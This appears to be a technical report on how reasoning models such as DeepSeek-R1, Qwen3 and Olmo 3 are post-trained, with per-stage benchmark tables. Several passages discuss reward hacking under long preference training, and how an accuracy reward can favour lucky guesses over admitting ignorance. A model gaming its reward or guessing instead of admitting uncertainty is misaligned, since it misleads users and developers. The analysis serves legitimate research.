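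A better reply is based on instruction following. Acting on explicit instructions is half of alignment as Ouyang and colleagues define it, and many instructions are easy to check. If a user asks for three bullet points, for example, a rule that counts them directly measures whether the model did what the user asked. The Qwen Team used such rules in general RL, the stage it most clearly directed at users.

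Lambert's definition of RLVR covers this case too. His team first planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but chose "verifiable" because in code and precise instruction following, a program can check a response even when many different responses are correct. "Verifiable" therefore describes how a developer computes the reward, not whether the reward concerns the user's wishes. The argument from the answer key applies to mathematics but not to every verifiable reward.

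Preference rewards don't correspond exactly to alignment either. DeepSeek-V3 judged pairs of responses partly on correctness, so the helpfulness reward overlapped with what an answer key measures. Lambert observes that developers mostly use RLHF to improve performance on specific skills, without measuring how well the model matches particular values. Some of R1's training on users' intentions also came before its preference stage. For the general examples in the second SFT, DeepSeek asked for chains of thought that begin by working out who the user is and what they need, including needs they haven't stated. Its researchers found that this made the model interpret requests more precisely. Ouyang and colleagues' definition of alignment covers unstated intentions as well as explicit instructions, and R1 was learning by imitation to look for those intentions before any reward model had scored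 it.

Karpathy's earlier writing even supports the opposite ranking of the two rewards. In the August 2024 passage, he contrasts a reward model's score, a proxy for what looks good to people, with the "actual" objective of solving the problem. As The Decoder reported, he illustrated this with AlphaGo, which learned to beat the best human Go players by playing against itself and maximizing wins. With RLHF, people would have compared pairs of board positions, perhaps 100,000 of them, and a reward model would have learned to imitate their impressions. Counting wins is a better way to train a program to win at Go, just as checking answers against a key is a better way to train a model to solve integrals than scoring how convincing its solutions look.

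Correctness still isn't all that person wants. They also want honesty, which Ouyang and colleagues include among their aims. Suppose a model answers a very hard question 16 times. In 15 responses it admits that it doesn't know, and in one it guesses and happens to be right. The lucky guess gets an advantage of +3.87 and each admission gets −0.26. If the guess had been wrong, all 16 responses would have scored zero and the model would have learned nothing from them. A plain accuracy reward can therefore favour guessing over admitting ignorance, but never the reverse. The reward in reasoning RL may not address manners or refusals, but it can affect honesty, and a developer who classed this stage as pure capability training might not think to check for that.

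Lambert himself tells his students that RLHF and RLVR use the same algorithms, that developers now train with mixed rewards, and that the clean distinction is "pedagogical, but in practice rare".

### InstructGPT was already a mixture

If combining several aims were enough to make a pipeline several methods, then RLHF was never one method. InstructGPT's PPO stage also included the updates on pretraining text that Ouyang and colleagues added to limit the losses on benchmarks. The objective of this variant, which they call PPO-ptx, has the form

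$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and γ sets its weight. The reward $r$ comes from labelers' rankings. The penalty keeps the model near one that had learned from labelers' demonstrations, and the last term is ordinary next-token prediction. Preference, imitation and pretraining therefore all influenced the final InstructGPT models in a single stage. Ouyang and colleagues had called the pretraining objective "misaligned", and they put it back into their alignment procedure to protect the model's abilities.

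Combining imitation with several kinds of reward doesn't make R1 and Qwen3 new, because OpenAI did the same with InstructGPT in 2022. OpenAI also combined them more tightly, since R1's training mostly alternated between imitation and reward. Someone who calls InstructGPT one method therefore can't refuse to call R1 one method just because it is a mixture. But the comparison doesn't show that either is one method, since a defender of separate optimizations can accept it and say that RLHF was always several methods.

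The remaining difference is how the developers judged the mixture. OpenAI's main measure was labeler preference, which it used to assess the others. The team chose SFT checkpoints partly by reward-model score, and it could call the pretraining term a success because the term reduced the drops in benchmark performance without lowering preference scores. DeepSeek ended reasoning RL when performance on reasoning tasks stopped improving, and kept preference training short because longer runs led to reward hacking. It made each decision without reference to the standard used for the other. This lack of a common measure supports the case for separate optimizations better than the number of ingredients does.

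## The view that the unity lies in how the stages fit together

On a third view, the stages of R1 and Qwen3 have different goals and standards but still form one procedure, because each stage produces something the next one needs. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds good solutions, and supervised fine-tuning builds them into a model, which gives the next round of RL a better starting point. This pattern predates reasoning models and first worked in a board game.

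### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The *expert* is a tree search, which examines one position by simulating thousands of continuations. The *apprentice* is a neural network that proposes a move immediately, without looking ahead. Each round has four steps:

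1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those records.
4. The new apprentice steers the next search towards promising moves.

Search finds better moves, and a network trained to imitate them can apply what it learned to positions that were never searched. In a test of the fourth step, search guided by the network won 97% of its games against unguided search. Using the network halved the search speed, but doubling the length of an unguided search gave a win rate of only 56%. Without using search, later apprentices outplayed experts from earlier in training. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) calls this a "cycle of mutual improvement" and notes that AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, also trains its network on search results.

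The two halves have different objectives. The search looks for moves that win, while the network minimizes

$$L = -\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\,\log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $n(s,a)$ counts how often the search tried move $a$ in position $s$, and $n(s)$ is the total for that position. The loss measures agreement with the search and contains no term for winning. If a method needs a single objective, expert iteration is two methods. Yet Anthony and colleagues present it as one algorithm, which seems right, since the network would have nothing to imitate without the search.

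### The same loop in language models

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) adapted the loop to written reasoning. They showed GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the fine-tuned model to write the next batch. An answer key replaced the expert as the means of telling good attempts from bad ones. Since the model learned nothing from questions it failed, the researchers also gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to that answer, and trained on the result as if there had been no hint. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, the model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

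In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) dropped the hints, which in early experiments had produced many more solutions with correct answers but faulty reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, samples many solutions, keeps the correct ones, fine-tunes on them and repeats this a few times. With Google's PaLM 2 models, it beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions in mathematics and coding, though the improvement shrank after a couple of rounds.

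They also showed that filtering and fine-tuning both raise the same quantity, $\mathcal{L}$, which is a lower bound on the log-probability of success:

$$\log P(\text{correct} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}(\theta, q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[\log P(\text{correct} \mid x, y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta).$$

Here $q$ is the distribution of the training examples. Filtering sets $q$ to the distribution that maximizes $\mathcal{L}$ for the current model, and fine-tuning then adjusts the parameters θ to maximize $\mathcal{L}$ for that $q$. Suppose the model is right 25% of the time. After filtering, $q$ is the model's distribution restricted to correct responses, and $\mathcal{L}$ = ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of every correct response, $\mathcal{L}$ rises to ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

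For ReST-EM, a proof shows that two different operations make up one procedure, provided both steps use the same definition of "correct". R1's training comes close to meeting this condition when it moves from reasoning RL to the second SFT, since the RL rewards right answers and the SFT data is selected for them, but not when DeepSeek adds poems and role-play to that data.

STaR and ReST-EM both restart training from the original model in every round. Zelikman and colleagues did this to avoid overfitting. Singh and colleagues found that continuing from the previous round's weights gave similar results on the training task but much worse results on other tasks. These concerns may explain why R1's second SFT started again from DeepSeek-V3-Base instead of continuing from the model already trained.

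DeepSeek also tried a method closer to the Hex algorithm, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists this attempt as a failure. The team split answers into parts, searched over the parts using a second network that estimated their value, trained both networks on the results, and repeated the process. Text has far more possible continuations than a chess position, so the team limited the branches, but this left the search stuck on mediocre answers. The value network was also hard to train. The final pipeline used RL in place of search.

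### One problem through R1's stages

DeepSeek prints one mathematics problem together with the response it used as SFT data. For a positive integer $n$, let $S_n$ be the smallest possible value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2},$$

where the $a_k$ are positive numbers that add up to 17. For exactly one $n$, $S_n$ is an integer. Each square root is the length of a diagonal step that goes up $2k-1$ and across $a_k$. The steps together go up $1 + 3 + \dots + (2n-1) = n^2$ and across 17, and the shortest route is a straight line, so $S_n = \sqrt{n^4 + 289}$. If this equals an integer $m$, then $(m - n^2)(m + n^2) = 289$. The factors 1 and 289 give $m = 145$ and $n = 12$, while 17 and 17 give $n = 0$, which the problem rules out.

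Only the problem's inclusion in the second SFT is documented. The rest of the path below illustrates how the pipeline handles problems of this kind.

R1-Zero attempts the problem 16 times, and a rule checks whether each final answer is 12, so a response that never considers the factors 17 and 17 earns the same reward as one that rules them out. After training, R1-Zero writes several more solutions, and DeepSeek keeps those that reach 12 in a readable format. DeepSeek-V3 then tidies the reasoning and adds a clean solution after it, with instructions to stay faithful to the reasoning and add no new steps. The edited text becomes one of the cold-start examples.

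During reasoning RL, the cold-start model again makes 16 attempts at the problem, this time with an additional reward for keeping to one language. After this stage, DeepSeek samples several new solutions from the trained model and discards those that are wrong or hard to read.

The printed response is one of those that were kept. It begins "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and starts with the geometry before switching to calculus. After reaching $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, it includes the comment that this "seems too simplified" and a review of the earlier steps. It ends with a check that $12^4 + 17^2 = 145^2$. DeepSeek-V3-Base is trained on the whole response, so SFT raises the probability of the doubts and rechecking as well as the algebra. The six small Qwen and Llama models are also trained on it, and R1 could be given the same problem again in the last RL stage.

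By then the base model has been given a solution to copy, and producing that solution took two rounds of RL and two rounds of filtering. The trace supports the third view better than the stage names do, because it shows RL and SFT being used on the same problem for the same purpose. A request for a poem would take a much shorter path, appearing first in the second SFT, with a response from DeepSeek-V3's pipeline, and then perhaps at the end of the last RL stage.

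### DeepSeek's reasons for alternating

DeepSeek itself explains combining RL and SFT mostly by which tasks suit each method. In discussing its "iterative pipeline", *DeepSeek-R1* recommends RL where a reliable reward exists, because a model can then discover reasoning that human examples don't contain. It recommends SFT for tasks such as creative writing and open-ended questions, where a good reward is hard to define. DeepSeek calls both indispensable, because RL alone would lead to reward hacking on such tasks, and SFT alone would prevent the model from improving its reasoning through exploration. Where DeepSeek had no reliable reward, it relied on SFT data made with human annotation and kept RL short.

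This is a good reason to use both SFT and RL, but not to alternate them. A developer could follow the same advice by training on mathematics with RL and on poems with SFT, in either order or at the same time. It also fits only part of what DeepSeek did. More than three quarters of the samples in the second SFT stage are mathematics, code, science and logic, where DeepSeek had reliable rewards and, by this reasoning, would not have needed SFT.

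Another appendix comes closer to explaining the reasoning samples. In it, DeepSeek argues that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model should first discover reasoning patterns by itself, and developers can then use those patterns to train other models. Expert iteration divides the work in the same way, using RL to discover patterns and SFT to store them. DeepSeek therefore had two reasons for SFT, one illustrated by the general samples and the other by the reasoning samples.

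### Membership by resemblance

On a weaker version of the view, the training of R1 and Qwen3 counts as RLHF because it resembles that of InstructGPT, the standard example, whether or not a mechanism connects the stages.

The idea comes from the philosophy of science. In his 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn separated two meanings of "paradigm". The wide one covers all the beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares. The narrow one refers to "concrete puzzle-solutions which, employed as models or examples, can replace explicit rules" (quoted in *Overview & Questions on Thomas Kuhn's 1969 Postscript*). Kuhn later called the first a "disciplinary matrix" and the second an "exemplar" (Kindi, *Kuhn's Paradigms*). A physics student who has solved enough pendulum problems, for example, can recognize a new problem of the same kind without a definition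 of that kind.

Kuhn was writing about scientists, and this report, not DeepSeek, applies his idea to R1. The way DeepSeek presents its work gives some support for doing so. *DeepSeek-R1* calls SFT followed by RL the "conventional post-training paradigm", cites InstructGPT as its source, and explains R1-Zero by how it departs from that paradigm. Researchers who learned post-training from InstructGPT would recognize most of R1's parts, including the fine-tuned starting point, the sampled responses, the reward and the KL penalty.

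Resemblance can explain why people use one name for all this without agreeing on a definition. It does little to settle whether the stages make up one method, because the answer depends on which example one starts from. Compared with InstructGPT, R1's reasoning RL looks like RLHF with an unusual reward. But R1 also resembles expert iteration, which involves no human preferences, and if one starts from the Hex program trained that way, R1's preference stage looks like an addition at the end.

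### When dependence shows one method

Supply chains are also a counterexample to the stronger version, that the stages are one procedure because each needs the one before it. A chair factory needs screws, but making screws and making chairs are separate trades. The screw maker would sell the same screws to a bicycle factory, and would have no reason to change them if the chair's seat were redesigned. Stages that depend on each other form one method only if changing one stage changes what the others should do. If $Q(a,b)$ is the quality of the final model when developers use settings $a$ in one stage and $b$ in another, the stages are separable when the best $b$ is the same for every $a$.

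Expert iteration passes this test. Anthony and colleagues write that the choices of expert and apprentice "must be considered together". They compared a network that learned only the search's chosen move with one that learned how the search had divided its effort among all the moves. The two had similar error rates in predicting the chosen move (47.0% and 47.7%), but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. It also suited the next round better, because the next search would rely on the network's estimates for every move, including those the expert had never played. The best target for the imitation step therefore depended on how the search would use the network.

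R1's cold start and reasoning RL pass too, and the reason lies in GRPO. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving a question, a group of 16 attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

$$1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}.$$

The model can learn from the accuracy reward only in such mixed groups. At $p$ = 0.25, 99% of groups are mixed. If a better cold start raises $p$ to 0.99, only 15% are mixed, so the developers need harder questions. The Qwen Team took this into account by selecting RL problems that its cold-start model could learn from.

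Other links between stages in R1 seem looser. DeepSeek reused general examples it had prepared for DeepSeek-V3, and a better or worse result from reasoning RL would have given it no obvious reason to choose different ones. It also fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on the data from the second SFT, changing little more than the learning rate and batch size. Those models had not been used in the earlier stages and got no RL afterwards, yet the 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024.

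By this test, pretraining also counts as part of the method, which defenders of the view may not want. In DeepSeek's early experiments, RL did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of base models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, whose longer responses became repetitive, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve in a separate run. DeepSeek concluded that RL from scratch needs a large base model and that small ones do better with distillation. The choice of base model thus changes what post-training should do, so pretraining meets the test. To exclude it, a defender has to say how strong an interaction must be before it counts.

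Experiments that delete a stage can't measure how strongly the stages fit together, because one process can depend on another even when the two are separate. An informative experiment would change one stage, retune the others, and check whether their best settings have changed.

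## What each stage changes in the model

DeepSeek and the Qwen Team published benchmark scores for their models after each stage, which allow a rough check on whether the stages are separate optimizations. If they are, reasoning RL should mainly raise scores in mathematics and code, and the stage with preference rewards should mainly raise scores for answers that people like. Two of R1's benchmarks fit this pattern closely, but several others don't.

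### R1's scores after each stage

DeepSeek calls its intermediate models Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3. Dev1 is the base model after the cold start, and Dev2 is Dev1 after reasoning RL. The second round of SFT started again from the base model and produced Dev3, which the last RL stage turned into R1. The scores come from the *DeepSeek-R1* paper.

| Benchmark | R1-Zero (RL only) | Dev1 (cold start) | Dev2 (reasoning RL) | Dev3 (second SFT) | R1 (last RL stage) |
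|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

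CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, Aider-Polyglot tests software engineering, and IF-Eval uses rules to check whether a response follows explicit instructions. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard consist of open-ended requests, on which GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answers with another model's. A higher score means that GPT-4 Turbo picks the tested model's answer more often.

Reasoning RL raised the AIME score by 15.0 points and the AlpacaEval score by 5.7, while the last stage raised them by 1.7 and 25.5 points, respectively. Reasoning RL accounts for 72% of the total AIME gain between Dev1 and R1, and the last stage accounts for 68% of the AlpacaEval gain. DeepSeek concludes that reasoning RL greatly improves reasoning and has little influence on benchmarks of user preference.

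The ArenaHard score is a partial exception, since it fell by 3.8 points during reasoning RL. Training on problems with checkable answers apparently led the judge to rate the model's other answers slightly lower.

Codeforces is a bigger exception. The rating rose by 153 points in reasoning RL and by 283 in the last stage, and the second gain reduced the share of human competitors ahead of the model from 7.9% to 3.7%. DeepSeek describes the last stage's gains in code and mathematics as marginal, which is true of AIME but not of Codeforces. The Codeforces rating probably rose so much because 1,300 of the stage's 1,700 steps were more reasoning RL. DeepSeek gives no scores for the model at step 1,300, so the table doesn't show the effect of those steps separately from that of the final 400, which added preference rewards. Most of the AlpacaEval gain probably came from the final 400, since the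 earlier round of reasoning RL had little effect on that benchmark.

Preference scores also improved well before training used any reward model. Dev1, which had learned from a few thousand edited solutions to reasoning problems, scored 25.4 points higher than R1-Zero on AlpacaEval, a gap as large as the last stage's gain. On ArenaHard it scored 23.4 points higher, while the last stage added only 16.7. It is therefore hard to credit only the last stage with moving R1 towards what people like. A fairer measure of the cold start would compare Dev1 with the base model, but the table leaves out the base model's scores.

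R1-Zero scored 77.9 on AIME, while Dev1 scored 59.0. DeepSeek attributes Dev1's weaker reasoning to the small number of cold-start examples. Dev1 didn't start from R1-Zero's weights, so the lower score doesn't show that the cold start damaged a good reasoner. More surprisingly, R1 still scored below R1-Zero on GPQA and CNMO. Making the reasoning readable may have lowered R1's scores, but R1-Zero's training also used more than twice as many GPU-hours as R1's. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of R1-Zero's responses to 65,536 tokens, and R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped. R1's first RL stage kept the lower limit throughout.

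Dev3 outscored Dev2, which generated most of Dev3's training data, by 4.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on CNMO. Filtering may explain this, because it kept only Dev2's successful outputs. The result fits expert iteration. Dev3 also gained 6.1 points on IF-Eval, slightly more than the final stage added, and 19.2 on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek credits the Aider-Polyglot gain partly to the new software engineering examples.

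### Two tests of conflict between R1's rewards

DeepSeek also tested whether R1's rewards conflict. When it trained with the helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while performance on Codeforces fell. DeepSeek calls this reward hacking and says systematic biases in a reward model can cause it.

The result is better evidence of conflict than of reward hacking. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model only on non-reasoning questions, so it wasn't meant to measure skill in programming contests. A model could become more helpful in conversation and worse at programming without exploiting any flaw in the reward, because both abilities depend on the same weights. To show hacking, DeepSeek would need evidence that people liked the highly rewarded responses less. The separate-optimizations view still predicts a conflict.

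In its second test, DeepSeek ran RL with and without the reward for keeping to one language, using a distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, about a hundredth of R1's size. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. With it, the model's language stayed consistent, its mathematics score was about the same, and its coding score was slightly lower. The small loss of performance that DeepSeek accepted for R1 is therefore an estimate from a much smaller model.

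The model mixed languages more as training went on, even though the accuracy reward doesn't score language. Perhaps responses that mixed languages were correct more often, so rewarding correctness also made mixing more common. The lower coding score with the language reward is consistent with this. Alternatively, the model may have drifted over many updates because no reward discouraged mixing.

### What Qwen3 gave up for versatility

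The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives scores by stage for Qwen3-32B but not for the 235B model. The scores start after reasoning RL, so they don't show the effect of the cold start. The non-thinking columns begin one stage later because fusion introduced that mode. Asterisks mark the Qwen Team's own unpublished tests.

| Benchmark | Thinking, after reasoning RL | Thinking, after fusion | Thinking, after general RL | Non-thinking, after fusion | Non-thinking, after general RL |
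|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolUse* | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 69.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| CounterFactQA* | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 65.2 | 70.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
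| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |

In thinking mode, general RL improved most of the abilities it targeted. Scores rose by 15.1 points on ToolUse, by 8.4 on Multi-IF, which tests instruction following in eight languages, and by 6.6 on IFEval. They rose by 6.8 on CounterFactQA, which tests whether the model recognizes that a question rests on something untrue. The model also became much better at using the mode the user asked for, and its score on another in-house test, which measures this, rose from 88.7 to 98.9. The gain in tool use depends heavily on the test, however, and was only 1.9 points on BFCL, the public benchmark.

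In mathematics and coding, however, the thinking mode got worse, losing 2.4 points on AIME and 2.7 on LiveCodeBench across fusion and general RL. Most of the AIME loss came during fusion, even though the Qwen Team had included the model's own good solutions in the fusion data to protect its reasoning. The team conjectures that training on a wider range of general tasks weakened the model's specialized ability to handle complex problems. It accepted the loss to make the model more versatile.

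The team didn't test this conjecture, and the non-thinking scores complicate it. General RL slightly raised AIME and LiveCodeBench scores in that mode, so the stage probably damaged something specific to long reasoning rather than mathematical or programming knowledge. R1's results suggest another possible cause. DeepSeek kept training on reasoning problems during its last stage, and R1's mathematics and coding scores went up, whereas the Qwen Team doesn't list mathematics among the abilities that general RL targeted. If continued practice explains the difference, the loss comes from the choice of tasks, and a preference stage need not cause such a loss.

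The gap between the two modes is also far larger than the effect of any stage in the table. After general RL, the same weights scored 81.4 on AIME with a long chain of thought and 31.0 without one. A stage that adds little knowledge can therefore change a benchmark score by altering how the model writes its response.

### Olmo 3, which had preference training in the middle

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) provides a check from outside DeepSeek and Alibaba. It describes reasoning models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the training data and the checkpoint after each stage. Olmo 3 Think went through SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then RL. The RL stage used rules to score mathematics, code and instruction following, and a language model to score general chat, so there were no separate reasoning and general stages.

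The table follows the 32-billion-parameter model. The institute released it after 750 steps of RL, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of RL | After 2,300 steps of RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.8 | 80.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
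| IFEval | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO, which developers usually use to match human preferences, raised the model's AlpacaEval score by 9.5 points. It also raised LiveCodeBench by 6.1 points and AIME 2025 by 4.5, more than the first 750 steps of RL added to either. The team intended DPO to improve reasoning. Each of the 200,000 training pairs contained a response from Qwen3-32B and one from Qwen3-0.6B, and the team assumed that the larger model reasons better, so no person or model had to compare the responses. DPO uses the same loss function whether the pairs reflect human preferences or differences in reasoning ability, so readers can infer little from the method's name about what it will change in a model.

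Ettinger and colleagues also report an experiment that helps separate the effect of the method from that of the data. More supervised training on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the SFT model worse, but DPO training that paired the same kind of responses with worse ones improved it. The model had apparently learned all it could from imitating such responses but could still learn from how they differed from worse ones. In the DeepSeek researchers' formula, DPO differs from SFT by giving the rejected response a negative coefficient.

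The RL stage then removed DPO's entire gain on AlpacaEval while further improving mathematics and instruction following. R1's ArenaHard score also fell during reasoning RL. But about a fifth of the prompts in Olmo's RL were general chat, with responses scored by a language model, so rewarding good chat in the same run was not enough to prevent the decline. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo, however, the AlpacaEval score rose from 50.6 to 52.1 during RL.

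Instruction-following scores show most clearly that a stage's effects depend on what it rewards. R1's reasoning RL included no instruction-following tasks and changed the IFEval score by only 0.3 points. Olmo's RL included about 30,000 prompts with constraints that a program could check, and its IFEval score rose by 13.2 points over the full run. Some of those constraints were the same kinds that IFEval uses, so part of the gain may come from training on prompts similar to the test.

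### What other researchers found in the checkpoints

Because Olmo 3's checkpoints are public, other researchers can study behaviour that the developers didn't set out to train. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined how its Think and Instruct models make risky choices. Neither DPO nor RL systematically changed those choices. The Instruct model's training starts from the Think model after SFT, and the paper suggests that this first SFT stage may be the main source of the differences between the two models.

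*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) likewise found the largest change at SFT in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the institute. The base model failed 194 times in 400 on a test of recalling information from the prompt. It failed 58 times after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL.

By contrast, RL had a clear effect in a test of how Olmo 3 judges sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) measured how well the model distinguishes coherent descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones. Its score was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and then 0.61 after two rounds of RL. Its score for detecting fabricated statistics was close to zero after SFT and never rose above 0.06.

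The findings on risk and recall suggest that a model's last training stage does not explain all of its character. SFT can set behaviour that no later reward measures, and later stages may leave it unchanged. Olmo 3 Think's SFT responses came largely from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so some of its habits may have come from those models. To remove such a habit, a developer would probably have to change the SFT data, because repeating the RL stage might not affect it.

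### Why a gain doesn't belong to its stage alone

Some of the differences in these tables are small enough to be noise. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, 0.54 on AIME 2024 and 0.29 on LiveCodeBench. The standard deviation of the difference between two single evaluations is √2 times as large, or about 1.75 points on AlpacaEval, so the 9.5-point fall during Olmo's RL is much larger than the noise. If Qwen3's scores are about as noisy, the 0.5 points it lost on AIME in general RL could be chance, but the 1.9 points it lost in fusion and both of its losses on LiveCodeBench probably aren't.

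Repeating an evaluation doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from using only 30 problems. During RL, Olmo 3 Think 7B lost 3.0 points on AIME 2024 and gained 1.9 on AIME 2025. Whether RL appears to have helped or harmed the model's mathematics depends on which exam is used.

Repeating an evaluation also doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. DeepSeek marks statistically significant differences in its table, but it sampled only different responses from the same checkpoints. The tables for R1 and Qwen3 each follow a single model through its stages. For Olmo 3, the team tried several learning rates for SFT and DPO and picked the best candidates partly by their benchmark scores. This is sensible, but it makes a gain at each stage more likely than it would be in a single unselected run.

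The stages also differ in their training data. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two teacher models in SFT, but only about 200,000 pairs in DPO. The researchers also tested each Think model with its chain of thought suppressed, to separate the effect of the weights from that of the format. This test could show whether a stage had improved the model's direct answers or only its use of long reasoning, but it couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the training data.

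The effect of stage order is also hard to determine, because each developer published results for only one order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists another open model, Apertus 1.5 8B, that was trained with RL before DPO. Comparing it with Olmo 3 wouldn't isolate the effect of order, because the two have different base models and data.

DeepSeek built the training pairs for its helpfulness reward model with the judging prompt from ArenaHard, one of the preference benchmarks. The last stage therefore rewarded R1 for satisfying much the same instructions that ArenaHard's judge follows, although DeepSeek-V3 judged in training and GPT-4 Turbo judged in the test. Some of the 16.7-point gain may reflect this overlap. Human votes support the final result. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous models' answers, R1 shared first place on 24 January 2025 in a ranking that adjusts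 for style. But DeepSeek reports no such votes for Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3, so the votes can't show which stage made people prefer its answers.

The gain from a stage can also depend on the model it starts from. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared RL after SFT with RL after on-policy distillation. The runs that followed SFT stopped improving by step 100, while those that followed distillation were still improving at step 260. The starting models had similar entropy, so the variety of their responses doesn't fully explain the difference. R1's 15.0-point gain on AIME during reasoning RL is therefore partly a result of its cold start.

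## Whether stages can be skipped or reordered

If the stages of R1 and Qwen3 are separate optimizations, a developer should be able to swap two, or leave one out and lose only what it taught. If they form one procedure, either change should also make the remaining stages work less well. Some companies have released models trained without the cold start or with preference training at the start of RL, and academic groups have tried similar changes on smaller models.

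### Leaving out the cold start

R1-Zero learned long reasoning without a cold start, and Mistral repeated the result with Magistral Medium. Mistral trained the model with RL on mathematics and code without first having it imitate long chains of thought. According to *Magistral* (2025), its score rose from 26.8 to 73.6 on AIME 2024 and from 29.1 to 59.4 on LiveCodeBench v5. But Mistral started from Mistral Medium 3 Instruct, a finished chat model, so it skipped only the SFT that teaches long reasoning.

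Mistral also put general training before reasoning RL, the reverse of R1's order, and the chat model kept its skills. Its score rose from 86.8 to 87.4 for following instructions and from 87.2 to 87.4 for calling functions. Neither test measures whether people liked the model's answers.

For the 24-billion-parameter Magistral Small, Mistral compared three kinds of training. The SFT examples were reasoning written by Magistral Medium.

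| Benchmark | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 65.4 | 65.8 | 70.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 55.6 | 51.9 | 62.8 |
| GPQA | 63.4 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.8 |

In Mistral's experiment, RL alone did about as well as SFT alone overall, which contradicts DeepSeek's experience that small models gain little from RL. SFT followed by RL did best on three of the four benchmarks, so the cold start helped but was not necessary. Some of that lead may come from more training, since the combined model went through both stages in full. Mistral chose the SFT checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, so AIME 2025 is the fairer of the two exams.

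RL does need some successes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests that RL might take a model from solving 10% of mathematics problems to 80%, but can't help one that solves none. RL also struggles when successes are rare, because GRPO can learn from correctness only when a group of sampled answers includes both right and wrong ones. At a success rate of 10%, 81% of groups of 16 do, but at 0.1% only 1.6% do.

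A cold start therefore matters most when the base model would hardly ever produce the desired kind of response by chance. *InftyThink+* (2026) describes a model that reasons over several rounds in a fixed structure. A pretrained model has read many ordinary worked solutions but probably very little text in that structure. RL collapsed when the researchers removed the cold start, but with it, scores on three benchmarks rose almost steadily. They limit this finding to their own setting.

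### What a cold start has to contain

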